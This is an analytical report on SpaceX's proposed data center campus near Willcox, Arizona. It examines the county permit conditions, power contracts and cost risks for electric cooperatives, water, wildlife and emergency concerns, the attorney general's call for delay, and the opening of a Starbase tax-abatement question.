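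Cleaning up an abandoned campus is another possible cost to the county. Under the March draft, the county may declare a data center abandoned after a year out of operation. The owner must submit a decommissioning plan with its building permit application, but does not routinely have to set aside money for this while the center is running. The commission can require a bond or similar guarantee in the permit itself if features of the site raise the risk of cleanup costs. The conditions De Leon describes include no such bond. The county could still ask for one after abandonment, but by then the company might have left or run out of money.

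### A site that keeps growing

SpaceX's plans cover far more land than they did in October. The original application and the county's 5 November public notice described about 747 acres on 31 parcels next to the power plant. Arizona Electric Power Cooperative owns about 400 of those acres and Southline Transmission about 348. The 30 November application covers about 1,351 acres on 51 parcels. It adds a 206-acre parcel west of U.S. 191 for construction staging and workers' parking, and 19 neighboring parcels totaling about 397 acres. SpaceX owns about 33 of those 397 acres and has the rest under contract.

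Staff would at first apply the permit only to the 747 acres in the notice. Under the conditions, the commission would acknowledge the larger layout, and county staff could approve later additions of land without a new vote if the change did not make things noticeably worse for neighbors. An increase in acreage would not by itself count as a material change. The county could permit the 206 acres of staging and parking separately.

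SpaceX's current design depends on this clause. It places all nine computing buildings on a northern property of about 797 acres, which combines the cooperative's land with the 19 added parcels. The permit would initially cover only about half of that property. Unless SpaceX redraws its plans, staff will have to add land to the permit before the company can complete the layout in its application.

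There is a reasonable case for the flexibility. The commissioners and the public can see the larger layout before the vote, so nobody would be approving an unknown expansion. SpaceX has not completed most of the purchases, and a new hearing after each one could take months without changing anything a neighbor would notice. Extra land can also help neighbors if SpaceX uses it to put the buildings farther from their homes. A limit on the project's effects may protect them better than a limit on its acreage.

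The objection is that staff would decide what those effects are without a public hearing, on a project whose dust and noise they already believe can't be fully mitigated. Some people near the added parcels may not have received a notice. For the solar plant, the county mailed notices to owners within half a mile. If it used a similar distance for SpaceX, it measured from the smaller site, without the added parcels.

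The site coverage limit could also grow with the land. Half of the 747-acre site is about 374 acres. If staff added the 19 parcels and applied the same percentage to the larger site, SpaceX could cover about 572 acres.

Taylor handled changes differently in his April conditions for the solar plant. Any change to the approved use counts as a modification and may require a new hearing. That wording leaves room for judgment, but whoever wants to avoid a hearing has to justify not holding one. The commissioners could use the same wording for SpaceX, or postpone the case while the county sends notices for the full site.

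### Conditions and promises

Staff's conditions would become "legally enforceable requirements" if the commission adopted them, according to a county web page that De Leon quoted. Under the March draft, an approval runs with the land, so the conditions would also bind anyone who later bought the campus.

A statement in a permit application is less binding than a permit condition, but it has some legal force. Under the county's zoning regulations, the zoning inspector may revoke a building permit if the application contained a false statement or a substantial misrepresentation of a material fact. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong does not meet either test. If the finished campus used 14 acre-feet of water in a year, it would exceed SpaceX's highest estimate by 40 percent without breaking any rule, but at 16 acre-feet it would breach the permit and the county could act.

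Residents at Mayes's town hall on 3 December called for binding pledges on water, power and jobs (Davis, 2026, *Residents seek binding pledges on SpaceX data center near Willcox*). Staff's conditions would set a binding limit on water and require a binding check on whether each phase has enough power. They would not guarantee the lower electric bills that SpaceX has advertised. The conditions that De Leon describes also include no minimum number of jobs, so the 1,000 permanent positions would remain a forecast.

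## Who pays for six gigawatts in Arizona

Whether electric bills in Cochise County rise or fall depends mostly on an electric service agreement that nobody has signed. De Leon reported, citing SpaceX's November letter to the planning commission, that the parties would be a SpaceX subsidiary, Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative (SSVEC) and Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (AEPCO). The county's conditions would require letters from both cooperatives about supply before each phase, but this agreement would set the price and the guarantees.

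### How the power would reach the campus

The two cooperatives would supply the campus with electricity. AEPCO would obtain it wholesale and carry it to the area over high-voltage lines, and SSVEC would sell it to SpaceX.

SSVEC has about 42,500 members in Cochise County and parts of Graham, Pima and Santa Cruz counties, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *December 3 2025 open meeting highlights* (2025). Those members alone would have to cover any costs SpaceX left unpaid at SSVEC. Unpaid costs at AEPCO could be shared by people far from Willcox, because AEPCO also supplies other local cooperatives, including Mohave Electric Cooperative at the opposite end of the state.

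### How much power that is

SSVEC puts the first phase at 1.5 GW, Tucson Daily Brief reported, and the full campus would draw 6 GW. At constant full load for a year (8,760 hours), the campus would use about 52.6 billion kWh, and the first phase alone would use about 13.1 billion kWh.

If each of SSVEC's members used 1,000 kWh a month, like the household in the earlier example, together they would use 510 million kWh a year. The first phase would use about 26 times as much and the full campus about 103 times as much. Farms and businesses use more than households, so the real ratios are lower, but SpaceX would still use far more electricity than all of SSVEC's other customers combined.

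The first phase, at 1.5 GW, is also large for the companies that would supply it. It is more than six times the output of AEPCO's newest solar farm in Cochise County, which produces 234 MW according to KGUN 9, a Tucson television station, and about a sixth of Arizona Public Service's record peak demand.

Attorney General Kris Mayes says the campus would need close to 20 percent of Arizona's current generating capacity and could put the state's energy supply at risk, Davis reported in the Arizona Daily Star. By her figure, Arizona has a little over 30 GW of capacity, and the first phase would need about 5 percent of it.

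The 20 percent figure is a share of capacity, the most that power plants can produce at once. Many plants run at that level for only part of the year, but a data center runs day and night, so its share of the electricity Arizona actually generates would be higher. SpaceX and AEPCO also plan to buy power from other western states, so Arizona's plants would not have to supply all of it if the transmission lines into Cochise County can carry the imports.

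### What state regulators can refuse

The Arizona Corporation Commission will decide whether the service agreement takes effect. Its fast-track process for large customers, which it approved unanimously on 12 August 2026, came from a joint request by AEPCO, SSVEC and four other cooperatives, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC approves measure to ensure electric cooperative customers don't pay for large* (2026). The cooperatives submit each agreement with a standard checklist of documents. Commission staff then check at least three things:

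- whether the agreement is in the public interest
- whether its rates are reasonable
- whether it ensures that no other class of customers subsidizes the large customer

The commissioners can then approve, deny or amend the agreement. Amending it may be the most useful option for members, because the commission could require a longer period of minimum payments or a larger guarantee without stopping the project.

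The subsidy test covers customers of AEPCO and the local cooperatives, but not customers of Arizona Public Service or Tucson Electric Power (TEP), who could pay more if the campus raised prices on the western wholesale market. Staff would also have to apply the test before the campus exists, using forecasts of its power use and the cost of power. An agreement could pass the test based on those forecasts and still produce a subsidy if SpaceX built only one phase.

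A December 2025 decision suggests how the commissioners see their role. They voted 4-1 to approve a contract between TEP and Humphrey's Peak Power, the company behind Project Blue, a planned data center near Tucson. Commissioner Rene Lopez said the developer could build what it wanted and that "we negotiate how we get that power to them", AZ Luminaria's *Arizona Corporation Commission gives green light to Project Blue power agreement* (2025) reported. He also said TEP had an obligation to "serve without discrimination", according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC approves TEP energy supply agreement ensures customer protections from costs* (2025).

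The majority argued that rejecting the contract would have left customers worse off, because the data center would have joined the grid anyway on a standard rate for heavy users, without the contract's protections. That argument is weaker for SpaceX, whose campus cannot receive retail power without the commission's approval. The campus also needs grid equipment that a standard rate would not provide, with about $500 million of work required for the first phase alone. A refusal would therefore probably stop the project, at least until the parties negotiated better terms.

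The commission also has authority over building transmission lines. At the same December meeting, it considered a 27-mile line for a wind and solar project in Apache County. The state's line siting committee had approved the line 8-2, but the commissioners unanimously sent the case back after county officials asked them to wait for a local permit. SpaceX's campus would eventually need new transmission lines, Davis reported, which would probably give the commission a second chance to say no.

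TEP's contract with Humphrey's Peak Power is the obvious model for SpaceX's, though it covers only 286 MW. It runs for ten years, requires a minimum monthly payment and phases in the load over 18 months. TEP's *Data center ESA* says the minimum payments will more than cover the cost of serving the project, even if it uses less power than it requested. The developer must also pay for new infrastructure that serves only its campus, but there could be disputes over who pays for equipment that also serves others.

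Commissioner Rachel Walden voted against the TEP contract because she thought it did too little to protect existing customers. She wanted a longer term, more upfront money to offset infrastructure needs, and early exit terms that would "make TEP whole". SpaceX has offered upfront money. The contract length and exit terms matter even more for SpaceX's campus, because its first phase is five times as large as the project in the TEP contract and SSVEC has far fewer customers to share a loss.

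### The promise of lower bills

SpaceX has stated its promise of lower bills in several ways, which De Leon compared:

| Where SpaceX wrote it | Reduction | Who would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 12 November | "Potentially" up to 20% | Cooperative members |
| Post on X, 25 November | Up to 40%, which "may" happen | SSVEC residential customers |
| Project web page | 10 to 40% for the life of the project | All SSVEC members |
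| Permit application of 30 November, summary | 10 to 40%, subject to state approval, funding limits and negotiations | "Qualified" SSVEC residential accounts |
| Same application, section on electric service | Roughly 20%, as an SSVEC estimate | SSVEC residential customers |

The web page has the most generous wording, with a reduction for every member that lasts as long as the project. The application covers only qualifying residential accounts, so a farm or a restaurant could get nothing. SpaceX told De Leon that 40 percent is "consistent with" the 10 to 40 percent range, but 40 percent is the top of that range, and a household expecting it could receive only 10.

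None of these statements binds SpaceX to reduce anyone's bill. The county's proposed conditions don't include a reduction, and in a letter included in SpaceX's application, SSVEC warned that the benefits "are not guaranteed". They depend on agreements still under negotiation and on state approval. The reduction would be binding only if it were in the service agreement that the Corporation Commission approves.

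The agreement would also need to specify the baseline for the 20 percent reduction. Using today's rate would set a fixed target. If the baseline were what the rate would otherwise have been, the reduction would depend on a calculation that members can't easily check, and their bills could still rise. The agreement would have to state which accounts qualify, when the reduction starts and what happens if SpaceX uses less power than planned.

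The size of the reduction is plausible. For a household that pays $150 a month, a 40 percent cut is worth $720 a year. If all 42,500 SSVEC members saved that much, the total would be $30.6 million a year, or about 0.06 cents for each of the full campus's 52.6 billion kWh. SpaceX could easily pay that, so it would give up little by putting the promise in the contract.

A 10 percent cut would save the same household $15 a month, and a smaller rise in wholesale power costs, 1.5 cents per kWh, would cancel it.

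### The yearly payments to members

On its project web page, SpaceX also advertises yearly benefits of $260 million for SSVEC members and $200 million for AEPCO members statewide. It describes the $260 million there as additional to the cut in residential bills, but in an email to De Leon on 3 December it said that the $260 million covers "residential bill relief, the SSVEC Foundation, and new capital credits". If the email is right, SpaceX counts the bill reduction twice on the web page.

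Divided equally, $260 million would be about $6,100 a year for each SSVEC member, more than three times the $1,800 the example household pays for electricity. Most members are unlikely to receive a check for that amount. A 40 percent cut for every household would use about $31 million under the assumptions above. The SSVEC Foundation, the cooperative's charitable arm, would receive at most $53 million, according to SpaceX's email. The remaining $176 million or so would have to be capital credits.

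Capital credits are a member's share of the money a cooperative has left after paying its costs. Cooperatives usually allocate them in proportion to what each member buys, and often pay them out years later. If SpaceX joined on ordinary terms and the other members used 510 million kWh a year, the full campus would account for about 99 percent of purchases and earn about 99 percent of the credits. Existing members would receive most of the money only if the service agreement or SSVEC's own rules divided it differently. Jason Bowling, SSVEC's chief executive, said in November that SpaceX was not a member "until they apply for membership".

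The summary of SpaceX's application gives a range of $13 million to $53 million a year for the foundation, but the section on electric service gives about $50 million to $60 million at full build-out. The first range closely matches a payment of 0.1 cents per kWh, which at constant full load would produce about $13 million a year from the first phase and $53 million from the finished campus. The promised bill reduction also has a fourfold range, from 10 to 40 percent, and the finished campus would be four times the size of the first phase.

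SpaceX may therefore have tied both promises to how much it builds. Members would then get the lower figures in the first years and the higher ones only if the company completed all four phases. The $260 million would equal about half a cent per kWh at full load. At that rate, the first phase would bring in only about $66 million. Any month when the computers ran below full power would bring in less.

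The county's conditions don't include any of the yearly sums either. The cooperatives could collect them only if the service agreement set the amounts, or at least the rate per kWh and a minimum.

### If SpaceX left after the lines were built

The stranded cost that SSVEC's members asked about in November could be very large. SpaceX estimates in its application that upgrading the grid for all four phases would cost about $3.6 billion, including roughly $500 million for the first. The company would pay for the equipment, and the cooperatives would own it.

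The table shows what would happen if the cooperatives borrowed the money instead, at 5 percent interest over 30 years, and SSVEC's 42,500 members had to repay all of it. The yearly payment would be the amount borrowed × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰), or about 6.5 percent of the loan.

| | First phase only | All four phases |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | $0.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Yearly payment | $32.5 million | $234 million |
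| Per SSVEC member, per year | $765 | $5,510 |
| Per SSVEC member, per month | $64 | $459 |

At 6 percent interest, the full cost would come to about $6,150 per member each year, roughly quadrupling the example household's $150 bill. No utility could realistically collect that much from its customers, so lenders or the other cooperatives might also lose money.

These are worst-case figures. AEPCO runs the high-voltage lines, so its other cooperatives might share the cost. The cooperatives might also find another customer for the equipment, since they told the Corporation Commission they were talking with several large companies. But that customer would have to need a great deal of power near Willcox. SpaceX looks more likely to leave after the first phase than after the last, because by the end of the last phase it would have spent about $50 billion on the site, by its own estimate.

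A contract as short as TEP's would not solve the problem if the cooperatives borrowed for 30 years. If SpaceX met every term of a ten-year contract and then left, the cooperatives would still owe about $2.9 billion of the full $3.6 billion.

### What SpaceX has offered to pay in advance

SpaceX says the cooperatives would not have to borrow, because it would pay for the upgrades in advance and post financial security before receiving power. If it did so, the loan payments in the table would disappear. Its letter of 24 November goes further than the application. In the application, SpaceX agrees to pay the $3.6 billion but, according to De Leon, does not promise to pay it early.

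The letter describes terms still under negotiation, though, and the cooperatives can't enforce them until all the parties have signed. "In advance" could mean that SpaceX pays for all four phases at the start, pays for each phase before construction, or reimburses the cooperatives in installments as work proceeds. Paying phase by phase would keep the cooperatives out of debt as long as they never ordered equipment for a phase before the money arrived.

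The timing of the financial security is a weaker point. The cooperatives must build the lines before power can flow, so if SpaceX posts the security just before the power starts, they would have to rely on the advance payments for protection during construction.

The cooperatives will own the lines once they are built and will have to maintain them. If annual upkeep cost 1 percent of the construction price, the finished upgrades would cost $36 million a year to maintain, or about $850 per SSVEC member. SpaceX would presumably cover this while it was a customer, but paying for construction in advance would not cover upkeep or removal after it left.

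The power itself may be a larger risk. At 5 cents per kWh, electricity for the full campus would cost about $2.6 billion a year, so the cooperatives would handle more money for power in less than 17 months than for all the grid upgrades. AEPCO might have to sign long-term contracts to secure that much supply. If SpaceX left, AEPCO could resell the power, but perhaps at a loss. A loss of one cent per kWh on the first phase's supply would total $131 million a year, about four times the yearly loan payment for that phase's lines.

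The cooperatives would avoid this risk if SpaceX signed the supply contracts itself, or if its financial security covered the resale losses. SpaceX has said only that it and AEPCO would buy the power, so how the service agreement divides responsibility between them will be one of its most important terms.

SSVEC's leaders have not publicly supported or opposed the project. Bowling told members on 18 November that the cooperative "has not endorsed the project" and that its job was to negotiate agreements that protect them. He also said the deal had "substantial potential benefits" that should be weighed alongside the risks. He insisted that the protections be written into enforceable agreements, and the benefits should be too.

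Members asked the board for a written guarantee that homes and small businesses would never pay higher rates to cover the project. SSVEC could give one, but it would be hard to check unless the cooperative kept the costs of serving SpaceX in separate accounts. Otherwise, a member whose rate rose in 2030 could not tell whether SpaceX, storm damage or the price of gas had caused the increase.

### Where the power would come from

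SpaceX says the neighboring Apache plant has no direct contract to supply the campus. A utility executive said in November that the campus would rely largely on solar and wind energy, Davis reported on 21 November. Opponents wanted enforceable commitments to renewable energy, but a utility chief executive said SpaceX would not make one in writing in the power deal, Davis reported on 27 November.

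The two statements are compatible. Solar and wind may be the cheapest power available in the region, in which case SpaceX and AEPCO would buy a lot of it without being required to. But they could still buy gas or coal power whenever it was cheaper or easier to get, so people who support the project because they expect it to run on renewable energy are relying on a forecast.

Matching the campus's yearly consumption with renewable energy would take about 18 GW of solar and wind farms, if together they averaged a third of their maximum output over a year. That is about 77 times the capacity of AEPCO's 234 MW solar farm and, by Mayes's figure, more than half of Arizona's current generating capacity. Renewable sources, including hydroelectric dams, produced 20.3 percent of Arizona's electricity in 2025, according to MAP AZ Dashboard's *Energy Use*. Nuclear power produced 26.9 percent, coal 7.9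 percent, and natural gas most of the rest.

Matching consumption over a year would still leave gaps at night. SpaceX's 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries could run the campus at full load for four hours, enough to cover an evening, when solar output falls and households use more power. A 12-hour winter night would require 72 gigawatt-hours, three times as much. Wind could supply some of it, but on a calm night the campus would need gas, nuclear, coal or hydroelectric power from the grid, or would have to use less power.

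The source of the power also affects who pays. A solar or wind farm has no fuel cost, so its owner can offer a fixed price for many years, while the price of power from a gas plant tends to follow the price of gas. Long contracts for new solar and wind farms would give SSVEC's other members some protection from rising wholesale prices, but would increase the amount of power that AEPCO had to resell if SpaceX left. Short-term purchases would give members less protection but leave AEPCO with less power to resell.

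Both cooperatives answered Mayes's concerns in letters to the county dated 30 November. The county posted them that evening, and Supervisor Kathleen Gomez urged residents to read them, De Leon reported. The letters give the commissioners the views of the organizations that know the local grid best, but neither they nor SpaceX's letter can substitute for a signed contract.

In its application, SpaceX describes the campus as a load that it can cut back when the grid is under strain. This could matter a lot to SSVEC's members, some of whom asked whether sudden changes in the campus's demand would disrupt their service. Batteries can absorb short swings, and cutting even a quarter of the full load in an emergency would free 1.5 GW for other customers. But SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep the campus running on a hot evening when power is scarce and it is earning rent from its computing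 capacity. To rely on these cuts, the cooperatives would need the right to order them and a deadline of minutes for SpaceX to comply.

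## Whether Arizona approval should wait for state and federal reviews

Because SpaceX still lacks most of the other approvals it needs, Attorney General Kris Mayes asked the Cochise commissioners on 19 November to postpone their vote until state and federal agencies had finished reviewing the project. If the commissioners approved the permit anyway, De Leon reported, she wanted it not to take effect, and the county to issue no building permits, until SpaceX had every state and federal approval.

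The county supervisors rejected her request in their letter of 1 December. The planning commission controls its own calendar and can still postpone, although the supervisors appoint its members.

### Mayes's argument and the supervisors' reply

Mayes's argument has four premises: the risks are large, the facts needed to judge them are missing, state and federal agencies will supply those facts, and a county approval granted before they do is hard to undo.

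Mayes told the commissioners that the first phase alone would need 62 percent more power than AEPCO now owns or has under contract, according to Focal News' *Mayes Urges Cochise County to Halt SpaceX Data Center Vote* (2026). She also pointed to thousands of batteries on a site with no fire district, and to as many as 5,500 construction workers using two-lane stretches of U.S. 191. In their reply, the supervisors cited the same 5,500 construction jobs and about 1,000 permanent ones, and wrote that "any unwarranted delay" would "cause real-world harm to working people in the area", De Leon reported.

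The harm from postponing approval depends on the length of the delay. Waiting a month would delay the jobs by about a month. Waiting for every approval could take years, because the later phases need transmission lines that nobody has yet proposed in detail. SpaceX might invest elsewhere during that time.

The two sides are closest to agreeing about the missing facts. The supervisors accept that expert studies are still to come, but wrote that the permit "will be the beginning, not the end, of the process" and that asking for the studies first puts "the cart before the horse". SpaceX argued that a delay would only push the later approvals back. That is partly true, because a company has little reason to pay for detailed engineering on land it may not be allowed to use. But even without a county permit, SpaceX could survey wildlife, consult the Army and finish negotiating its power contract,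 and the commissioners would then know more when they voted.

SpaceX offered to accept conditions instead of a delay. For example, Mayes had asked the county to commission an independent traffic study, and SpaceX said it would pay for an independent review of its own study. An outside reviewer can catch errors, but SpaceX's consultants would still have chosen the study's assumptions. The wording of the offers is also unclear, because De Leon found that SpaceX's letter refers readers to "Section 8" for the conditions, while Section 8 of the posted version is about jobs.

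Mayes's third premise is the weakest, because no agency is responsible for some of the questions she raised. For example, federal law generally requires an environmental study only when a federal agency must make a decision of its own, such as whether to grant a permit or loan. A campus on private land that buys power from the grid may involve few such decisions. Her fallback has the same problem, because the county would have to list which approvals count.

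In response to the last premise, Supervisor Kathleen Gomez said that commission approval would not make the project "a done deal". Whether she is right depends on state law and on what the later reviewers can refuse.

### What Arizona law allows

The supervisors are right that land use belongs to the counties. Title 11 of the Arizona Revised Statutes authorizes county supervisors to adopt zoning ordinances, and no statute gives the attorney general a veto over a county permit. County staff made a similar point in February in Cochise County's *Data Centers* (2026), which cites the state's zoning enabling act and describes state oversight of data centers as minimal. Mayes does not contest this. De Leon reported that she said in a radio interview on 3 December that it was "within the county's right" to move forward with an initial approval.

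The supervisors also complained that her letter "does not contain a single legal reference" and deserved no more weight than one from a private citizen living outside the county. The lack of legal references would matter more if she had ordered a delay, but she only requested one, and the commissioners can continue a hearing to a later date without her citing a statute. Her position also differs from a private citizen's because her office enforces several of the laws that the campus would have to obey. Under a 2016 state law, any legislator can ask the attorney general to investigate whether a county's governing body has broken state law, and a county that refuses to correct a violation can lose its share of state revenue. That law could matter if the permit reached the supervisors on appeal, but it wouldn't apply to a decision merely because it was hasty.

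A moratorium is harder for a county to adopt than a postponement. The county must hold public hearings and show that not having one would overload water and sewer systems or endanger public health and safety, CALÓ News reported. County staff said in April that those conditions were not met. Postponing one hearing to a fixed date is a much smaller step, but if the postponement had no end date, SpaceX might argue that it amounted to a moratorium.

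State law partly supports Mayes's claim that an approval is hard to undo. Proposition 207, which Arizona voters passed in 2006, entitles landowners to compensation when a new land-use law reduces their existing rights and the value of their property, with exceptions for purposes such as public health and safety. If a court treated the permit as an existing right, the state might have to pay SpaceX before applying a later data center moratorium to the campus. Lawmakers could avoid that cost by exempting approved projects, but then the moratorium would not cover the campus. Mayes's fallback would weaken SpaceX's claim to compensation, because the permit would not yet be in effect.

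### The reviews that would follow

SpaceX, the supervisors' chairman Frank Antenori and county staff have each described parts of what comes after the permit. Together they give this list:

| Review or agreement | Who decides | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Electric service agreement | Arizona Corporation Commission | The campus gets no retail power |
| New high-voltage lines | State line siting committee and the Corporation Commission | Later phases may lack power |
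| Development agreement | County supervisors | No building permits, if the commission adopts staff's conditions |
| Grid readiness for each phase | The two electric cooperatives | That phase stays unconnected |
| Entrance on U.S. 191 and traffic study | Arizona Department of Transportation | No land clearing |
| Dust and stormwater approvals | State environmental agency | No land clearing |
| Land-clearing permit, drainage report and any floodplain permit | County staff | No land clearing |
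| Air quality, hazardous materials and water permits | State agencies | SpaceX must change the equipment or activity concerned |
| Building permits | County staff, with outside experts | No buildings |

Any of these reviews could delay the campus, but few are likely to end it. The Corporation Commission and the supervisors have wide discretion, but most of the other reviewers apply technical standards. If SpaceX's drainage plan fails review, the company can submit a better one.

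Gomez is therefore right that the project could still stop after a yes vote, but the later reviews would mostly determine how SpaceX builds. The power lines are an exception, because under Cochise County's data center rules a campus permit cannot authorize transmission lines, substations or other off-site works.

### Water in the Willcox basin

Groundwater is falling sharply in many parts of the Willcox basin, causing the land to sink and crack, according to state findings summarized by K101, a local radio station. Two years ago the state placed the basin under special management to slow the depletion. On 24 November a resident told the supervisors that state maps show sinking and cracked ground near the Apache power plant, which is beside the SpaceX site, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise supervisors to answer attorney general's call to delay SpaceX data center* (2026).

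With dry cooling, SpaceX's routine water use would be small, at 7 to 10 acre-feet a year by its own estimate. The sealed cooling system also needs a one-time fill of 3 million to 6 million gallons, or about 9 to 18 acre-feet.

Mayes objected that these figures omit the water used to generate the campus's electricity. She wrote that a 1 GW gas plant running continuously withdraws 3.6 million to 6.8 million gallons a day. That is about 4,000 to 7,600 acre-feet a year, or at least 270 times staff's 15 acre-foot cap on routine use, and such a plant would supply only one-sixth of the power the full campus would use. Her objection is fair for the project's total water use but weaker for local wells, because solar panels and wind turbines use almost no water and gas plants elsewhere in the West would draw from other sources. The local risk is that the Apache plant might run more often and need more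 water, which the permit's cap would not cover.

The City of Willcox, which does not oppose the project, asked SpaceX to offset twice the water it uses by paying to reduce farm pumping nearby. If SpaceX used the full 15 acre-feet, it would have to save 30. On a farm that used three acre-feet per irrigated acre, leaving ten acres unirrigated would be enough. The offset would be cheap and would leave the basin slightly better off, but the conditions De Leon describes do not include it.

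One resident was concerned that heat from the computers would collect in the basin and make orchards need more water. She calculated that one extra inch of irrigation on 12,000 acres of pecans and pistachios would take about 332 million gallons, or roughly 1,000 acre-feet. The campus would release up to 6 GW of heat, which averages a little over one watt per square meter across the basin's roughly 1,900 square miles, or about half a percent of average sunlight. The effect could still be larger near the campus on still, cold nights, and none of the reviews in the table is clearly responsible for studying it.

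### Cranes and shorebirds

Sandhill cranes winter on the Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed next to the site, and draw tourists to the area. Staff's conditions would require wildlife surveys before digging, but not the buried power lines or winter break in construction that the Arizona Game and Fish Department recommended.

The project is a greater concern for the shorebirds that winter in the area than for the cranes, according to Davis (2026), in *SpaceX data center could disrupt famous Arizona birding area*. If the surveys later showed that shorebirds depend on part of the site, the commissioners would already have approved a data center there, and the department could advise SpaceX but not stop it.

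A postponement could produce useful evidence about the birds, since they are present in December. A survey this winter would delay SpaceX by a few months at most. The state's line siting committee could return to the question of burying the lines later, because Arizona law requires it to consider wildlife when it reviews a high-voltage line.

### Fire and emergency cover

The site lies about three miles north of the Sunsites-Pearce Fire District. Mayes said it would have about 6,150 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries roughly the size of shipping containers. For a total of 24 gigawatt-hours, each would hold about 3.9 megawatt-hours.

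The county's Local Emergency Planning Committee, an advisory body, discussed the project on 12 November. A resident cited a plan in the application that showed 2,520 batteries on 17 acres and asked whether the figures were consistent, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Emergency panel wants responder study, battery data for AI data center* (2026). At 3.9 megawatt-hours each, 2,520 batteries would hold less than half of the planned energy, so the plan may have covered only part of the site. Fire planners would need to know which figure is right.

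A SpaceX representative told the committee that the spacing between units would make it "impossible" for fire to spread from one battery module to the next. The chair replied that firefighters exist to deal with the impossible. He said he knew of no agency in the county that could handle such a fire on its own, and noted that winds there can reach 60 miles an hour and that only one highway leads in and out.

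The committee then approved six recommendations:

- an assessment of what local first responders can handle
- more information about the batteries
- an emergency plan for the campus's particular hazards
- a fire subscription agreement with the local district
- visits to the site by the committee
- training at the site for the committee and the local fire department

SpaceX accepted all six on 24 November and agreed to pay for them. It had already told the committee it expected to employ 20 to 30 fire personnel, and about 10 medical staff during construction.

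Levi Garner, the Sunsites-Pearce fire chief, wanted SpaceX to sign a contract with local responders before the county issues building permits. He called construction the riskiest phase and compared the arrival of its workforce to adding the city of Benson. Staff would require the development agreement before permits are issued, and it could cover emergency services, but SpaceX would sign it with the county and not necessarily with Garner's district.

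The committee's chair estimated that emergency planning would take at least six months and realistically a year. Counted from the November meeting, the plan would be ready between mid-May and November 2027, but SpaceX wants to start construction in April. A well-paid contractor might work faster, and SpaceX could clear land before getting a building permit. But staff's conditions would already delay the buildings until the county approves an emergency plan, much as Mayes wants to delay the permit until other approvals are granted.

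The committee may have no power to demand information later. Daniel Duchon, the county's emergency management director, said the committee's authority comes from Tier II reporting, the inventories that federal law requires from facilities holding hazardous chemicals above certain amounts. A SpaceX representative said regulators generally treat batteries as industrial equipment, not reportable chemicals. If that is correct, the committee would have to rely on SpaceX's promise for access to the site, unless the county wrote that promise into the permit or the development agreement.

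### The Army's testing range

Fort Huachuca, an Army post in Cochise County, told the county that the campus would sit inside a range used for electronics testing and training. It asked SpaceX to submit its battery systems, including where they come from, to a Defense Department review. County staff replied that the county would handle this when it issued building permits. SpaceX promised to consult the post and its Electronic Proving Ground, which tests equipment at the playa, and to address any written concerns before the first building permit.

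Mayes suggested that the military might also need to assess the campus's electromagnetic effects. Large power converters and computers emit radio noise, and a testing range is useful partly because it has little such noise. The amount reaching the Army's instruments would depend on the campus's design and shielding, and SpaceX has not published measurements.

Interference is perhaps the question that most needs settling before the vote. SpaceX could replace a battery supplier fairly late, but if shielding failed to solve an interference problem, it might have to move the campus. According to De Leon's account of the Army's comments, however, the Army has not publicly asked for a postponement. The commissioners could ask the Army post whether consultation before building permits are issued is early enough.

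### Supporters and opponents

More than 40 people spoke at Mayes's town hall near the site on 3 December, and most opposed the project. They worried about wells, electricity, cranes, traffic and noise, and about whether local people would get the jobs. A woman who rescues horses less than two miles from the site asked, "How will they protect those of us that truly live here?" Several speakers said the county's permit rules were not written for a project this large, or that they had not had time to read documents posted the day before.

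Mayes said her staff had met SpaceX by video two days earlier and had not received all the answers they needed. She wanted the company to take questions in public, and said of its promises, "you better get it in writing." Krasean (2026), *AG Kris Mayes demands written promises from SpaceX over Willcox data*, likewise reported that she called for legally enforceable commitments. The demand is reasonable, but it does not clearly favor a delay, because SpaceX says it supports making its water promises enforceable conditions and the permit is the first document that could include them.

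Her own example is the $11 million settlement her office reached in January with Riverview, a dairy that pumps groundwater near Willcox. Riverview agreed to pay for replacing neighbors' dried-up wells and to take 2,000 acres out of irrigated farming over 12 years. The settlement shows that the state can obtain binding terms without controlling a land-use permit, but it came after the neighbors' wells had dried up.

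At the town hall, a Willcox man who supported the data center said opposing it would make him "a total hypocrite" because he uses his phone every day. He asked why the dairy had not caused a similar outcry. Another supporter said she trusted the cooperatives and the supervisors. Elsewhere, the area's three state legislators, Lupe Diaz, David Gowan and Gail Griffin, asked for approval, as did Benson Mayor Joe Konrad, the city manager and a regional economic development group.

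Jobs are central to the supervisors' case for moving quickly, but they may not go to residents. SpaceX advertised "1,000 local permanent jobs" on X, while its application forecasts about 1,000 permanent jobs, including on-site contractors. People looking for work have a real interest in an early decision, but a local hiring requirement in the development agreement would protect them better than an advertisement.

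### The political background

The supervisors and Mayes were in conflict before SpaceX applied. Aluminum Dynamics had dropped plans for a recycling plant in Benson, and in July the supervisors asked the county attorney to examine whether Mayes had "exceeded her authority" by involving herself in local development projects. The county then requested her office's records. Gomez says Mayes refused to release them, while Mayes's office says it withheld only what the law allows.

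On 24 November the supervisors voted 3-0 to work with the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, and to let the county attorney go to court over the records. They also voted that day to answer Mayes's letter about SpaceX.

In their reply, they questioned whether she wanted an informed decision or "personal political gain". They noted that she had lost Cochise County by more than 10 percentage points in November, and asked whether she wanted the delay so that a statewide pause could take effect first. The question is fair, because she had called for such a pause in August. Whatever her motive, a delay into 2027 would give lawmakers time to act. She told a supporter at the town hall that she was "not flatly opposed to data centers".

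The supervisors also asked Mayes how taking a side before the public hearing was consistent with a fair process. The same question applies to the supervisors because they would decide an appeal, although their letter was about timing and did not formally endorse the permit.

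## The Starbase vote on a property tax abatement

Two of the three Starbase commissioners who will consider SpaceX's tax break work for the company, which raises a more basic doubt about impartiality than the one in Cochise County. Their vote will decide whether the campus pays the city's property tax, but it cannot stop the campus.

### What a Texas city can give up

Property owners in Texas pay separate taxes to the city, the county, the school district and sometimes other local bodies, each of which sets its own rate every year. Chapter 312 of the state tax code lets all of these bodies except school districts temporarily waive their tax.

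Under the Texas Tax Code's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act*, a city must first adopt guidelines for tax abatements and a resolution making itself eligible to grant them. The Texas Comptroller advises passing that resolution well before the vote on an abatement, so that the public and other taxing bodies have time to consider the deal. The property must also be in a reinvestment zone, where the law permits such agreements. Greenwood reported that the Starbase site is eligible because it is in the Cameron County Enterprise Zone.

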